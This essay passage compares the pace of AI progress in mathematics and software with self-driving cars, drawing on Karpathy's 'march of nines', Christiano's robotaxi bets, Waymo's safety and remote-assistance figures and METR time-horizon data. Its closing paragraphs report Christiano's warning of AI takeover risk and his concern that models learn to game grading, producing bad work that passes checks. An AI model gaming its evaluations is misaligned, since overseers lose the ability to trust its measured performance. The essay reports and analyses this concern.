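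The events of 2026 are the clearest test so far of the order in which AI acquires skills. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked the best AI models because they couldn't reliably multiply. In recent months AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. But no car can drive itself everywhere yet, and Musk now predicts that one will next year.

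That seems to support Moravec, though it depends on how well a machine must perform each skill for it to count. Brooks recalls that in 1987 the German researcher Ernst Dickmanns announced that a car had driven itself along the autobahn outside Munich at 90 kilometres an hour. In 2020, when language models were still bad at arithmetic, Waymo was carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. So machines could drive in some places, though not everywhere, long before they could do research mathematics.

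Mathematics also has an advantage that has little to do with evolution, which is that computer programs can check proofs. A day after Alpöge released the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independently written programs had checked it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes further checks by a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. His guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still takes thirteen steps on trust, so people could confirm the proof well before they could follow it. No program can check driving in this way. An AI can also fail at a proof a thousand times in private and publish the attempt that worked, while a car has to drive correctly in traffic every time. These differences may explain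 as well as Moravec's paradox does why mathematics came before driving, and they would apply to other work where mistakes do serious harm and results are hard to check.

AI does not have to master driving before it can do the hardest intellectual work. Anyone waiting for a car that could drive anywhere as an early sign of powerful AI would have had no warning of AI's advances in mathematics. Brooks is still right that AGI cannot come before self-driving cars, because an AI that can do everything people can do must be able to drive. Since no car can yet drive anywhere, nobody has built such an AI. But we can't tell from this how many years away it is, or how much other work machines will take over before they can drive.

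## What Andrej Karpathy and Paul Christiano learned from self-driving cars

Brooks used self-driving cars to argue about the order in which machines will master skills, while Andrej Karpathy and Paul Christiano drew lessons from them about how long it takes to turn a machine that usually works into one that people can rely on. Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, led Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who pioneered training AI on human feedback, followed the industry only from outside, but he bet on it and lost. They disagree about how much of the delay in self-driving will recur in other kinds of work.

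### The march of nines

Around 2014, a friend who worked on what is now Waymo took Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close. In a June 2025 talk that Electrek (2025) reported, he dated the ride to 2013. He wrote about self-driving as a case study for AGI in a January 2024 essay and returned to the subject in October 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

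Karpathy attributes the long wait to what he calls a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. The second nine is 99%, the third is 99.9%, and each takes about as much work as the one before. He says his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla, with more to go. The gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures can do serious harm, as they can on the road.

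The nines matter even more when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance of finishing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Almost none |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

Each extra nine of reliability per step lets an AI complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. An AI with one nine, meaning it gets 90% of steps right, can look impressive on any single step and still be useless for a task that takes a day.

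Karpathy thinks software has the same problem. Mistakes hardly matter in "vibe coding", where someone lets an AI write a program for fun, but a mistake in production code can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel pointed out that human drivers make a mistake only about once every seven years. It would be hard to release a coding agent that had to meet that standard, and an AI writes code so quickly that it would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner than a person.

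Software has corner cases too. Karpathy says that when he used AI models on his nanochat project, they kept misinterpreting its unusual code because they had learned how programmers on the internet typically do things (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Karpathy expected AI agents to need about a decade before they could work like an employee or an intern. He listed several things they lacked, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, but his estimate was an intuition ("it just feels like a decade to me") that came from watching about 15 years of predictions in AI. He didn't calculate it from the nines of reliability.

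### Christiano's bet on ten cities

In early 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made about a dozen similar bets. That April he put the chance at 60%. His estimate was 50% to 60% by mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. By the deadline, Phoenix was the only city that clearly counted.

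In July 2023, Christiano thought he should have said 30% to 40% on the evidence he had in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, and the experts' doubts reflected obstacles they couldn't easily put into words. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Companies had come close enough by 2023 that the date of the tenth city depended on things like the pandemic, which had set back ride-hailing.

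Christiano's dozen lost bets all depended on the same event, so they are weaker evidence against his judgment than a dozen separate mistakes would be. Suppose a sceptic had given that event a 20% chance, compared with Christiano's 60%, and you had trusted them equally. The sceptic gave the actual outcome an 80% chance and Christiano gave it 40%, so you should now trust the sceptic twice as much as Christiano, but you would still have reason to listen to Christiano.

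His next forecast was much better. In July 2023, someone asked him when ten of the fifty largest US cities would have a robotaxi that anyone could hail, and he gave a median of about two and a half years, or roughly January 2026. Waymo opened in four more cities on 24 February 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026). Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) counts ten metropolitan areas from that day. By that count, Waymo met the original bet's condition about two years and seven months late, and the new forecast was off by about a month.

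A strict judge might pick a later date. Riders in the four new cities needed an invitation at first, and people had already argued in 2023 about whether San Francisco counted while it had a waiting list. Orlando also isn't among the fifty largest cities. But in September Waymo began opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

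### What Christiano thinks people get wrong

Unlike many people, Christiano doesn't remember self-driving as a case of experts getting carried away. Almost everyone he spoke to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He attributed the impression of wild optimism to the companies' high valuations, vague headlines and "Elon Musk saying things". He argued that even the valuations could make sense if investors thought there was a modest chance of a huge business.

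He is probably right about the engineers he met, but he met only three. Musk was also less unusual among executives than this suggests, since the predictions that Brooks counts as failed came from many companies. Engineers probably had private doubts about the dates their employers announced. If so, the lesson is to ask engineers about timelines rather than rely on company announcements.

Christiano accepts part of the popular lesson. He wrote that there is a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", much bigger than academic benchmark scores suggest, and he expected the same gap throughout machine learning. He also decided to give slightly more weight to sceptical starting assumptions. He kept the change small because his predictions about AI over those seven years had missed about equally often in both directions.

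In the same reflection, Christiano gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He now thought he should have given the ten cities about the same probability, but he trusted the AI estimate more. He had spent thousands of hours on AI, and the specialists he most respected thought 30% was too low, whereas people in the car industry had thought his self-driving estimate was too high. Karpathy's decade, counted from 2025, ends in 2035, two years after Christiano's date.

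### How many nines Waymo has

Karpathy said in the interview that self-driving was "nowhere near done". He said Waymo had very few cars, and that they weren't economical and relied on remote staff, which Brooks also objects to. "We haven't actually removed the person," Karpathy said, only moved them out of sight. He added that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's operation. Much more about it is public now, and how reliable the cars look depends on what one counts as a failure.

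Waymo has many nines of reliability if a failure means seriously hurting someone. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which is about three crashes instead of about 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Waymo made these calculations itself, adjusting for the streets its cars use, and acknowledges that no comparison between people and driverless cars is perfect. Still, the gap is too large to be explained by small differences in counting.

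The cars do much worse if needing help counts as a failure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that they stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, about 4 times per 100 rides. That is roughly once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. So Karpathy was right that people are still involved, but a stop every 200 miles also means that nobody is steering these cars remotely most of the time.

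Waymo's freeway service shows how a problem can return after a company thinks it has fixed it. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 because its cars were driving into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix and resumed in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then banned the company from all its freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*), and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere else. Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets, so the 95% figure doesn't measure freeway safety.

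Waymo has still grown quickly. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and was in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). But its forecasts have also been too optimistic. In February, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it was on track for over a million rides a week by the end of the year. In November it was giving about half that many. It had also planned to start commercial service in London in September, but it still had no permit by the middle of that month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026).

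Karpathy's doubts about cost have held up better than his doubts about scale. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles that quarter without a passenger.

### Whether other work is like driving

Christiano's main objection to applying the lesson elsewhere is that driving is an unusual job. Most minutes are easy, but a driver has to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Software engineers can test their code and fix it before anyone uses it, so Christiano saw little reason to expect reliability to delay the automation of their work as much.

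Checking each step could greatly improve the results of the AI that gets each step right 90% of the time. Suppose the check catches nine out of ten mistakes and never rejects good work, and the AI tries again whenever a step fails. About 99% of the accepted steps are then right, so the check adds a nine without any improvement in the AI, and the chance of finishing 20 steps correctly rises from 12% to about 80%. Waymo's cars do something similar when they stop and ask for help, but they can only do it when there is time to stop.

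Karpathy would presumably reply that some software mistakes get past every test, and that a security hole may do damage before anyone notices it. That is true of banks and hospitals, but less true of most office work, where a colleague reads the draft before it goes out. Sidewalk delivery robots support the idea that the consequences of failure determine how quickly automation arrives. One of Christiano's readers noted that robots made by the company Starship had been delivering groceries for years without constant human oversight, at speeds where a mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone.

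Another reader raised a difference in hardware. A language model can run in a data centre and grow as large as its owner can afford, but the neural network that drives a Tesla has to run on a low-power chip in the car. By the reader's rough estimate, the chip used 36 watts, or less than 1% of the battery over ten hours of driving. Ten times the computing power would reduce the car's range by about 6%, and a hundred times would reduce it drastically. The extra chips might also cost more than buyers would pay. If bigger networks are more reliable, cars have lacked a way to improve that developers of language models have used heavily.

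Patel put a version of this point to Karpathy, who thought it "roughly right". Patel also argued that a new copy of a model costs far less than a new car, and that language models already have much of the common sense that self-driving engineers had to build from scratch. Karpathy agreed about the cost, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. He was less sure about the models' common sense, because they still had so many gaps.

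### How fast the nines are coming

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research group METR, introduced a measure of AI progress that allows a rough comparison with Karpathy's years at Tesla. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new software tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

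Half the time is not even one nine. If failures were equally likely at every point in a task, a 27-hour horizon would shrink like this at higher success rates:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 90% | About 4 hours |
| 99% | About 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 2 minutes |

These are calculations from METR's 50% figure, not measurements, and real failures probably cluster in certain kinds of task. They give Karpathy a good deal of support, since a model that can do three days' work half the time could be trusted to succeed 99.9% of the time only on tasks of about two minutes.

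But under the same assumption, this could change quickly. Adding a nine of reliability at any given task length means cutting the failure rate tenfold. That takes a little over three doublings of the horizon, or about a year at the pace METR reports, whereas Karpathy's team at Tesla needed 20 to 30 months per nine. Steady exponential progress is therefore compatible with a march of nines, and a forecast depends on how long each nine takes.

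OpenAI's figures from its own researchers suggest slower progress. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By the same rough arithmetic, that is one nine in about two years, close to Tesla's pace. Two data points make a weak trend, and researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved.

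A 27-hour horizon would imply success on more than 90% of three-hour tasks, twice the rate OpenAI saw. The tasks and models differ, but this is the gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness that Christiano had warned about. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These numbers fit what one of Christiano's readers predicted in 2023, based on self-driving cars, that AI would work as a supervised assistant well before it could replace whole jobs.

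AI models are missing nines of reliability even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) consists of 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants. This drop is unsurprising, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get five independent tries in a row right about 86% of the time. Nearly three quarters of the errors came from visual perception, which matters more for driving than for programming.

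Karpathy has since drawn attention to the same unevenness. Willison (2026) cites a post in which he describes a growing gap in how people understand AI, depending on which product they use and what they use it for. OpenAI's free voice mode, Karpathy noted, still fumbles very simple questions. (It runs on a much older model.)

Christiano has become far more alarmed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He gave no percentage, and a takeover is a different event from the transformative AI that he gave a 30% chance of arriving by 2033. But an AI able to take over would have to be very capable, so he seems to expect such systems much sooner than he did in 2023.

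His reason complicates his earlier argument about checking. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A check adds a nine of reliability only if it catches bad work. If a model learns to produce bad work that passes, its measured success rate will rise without the model becoming more reliable.
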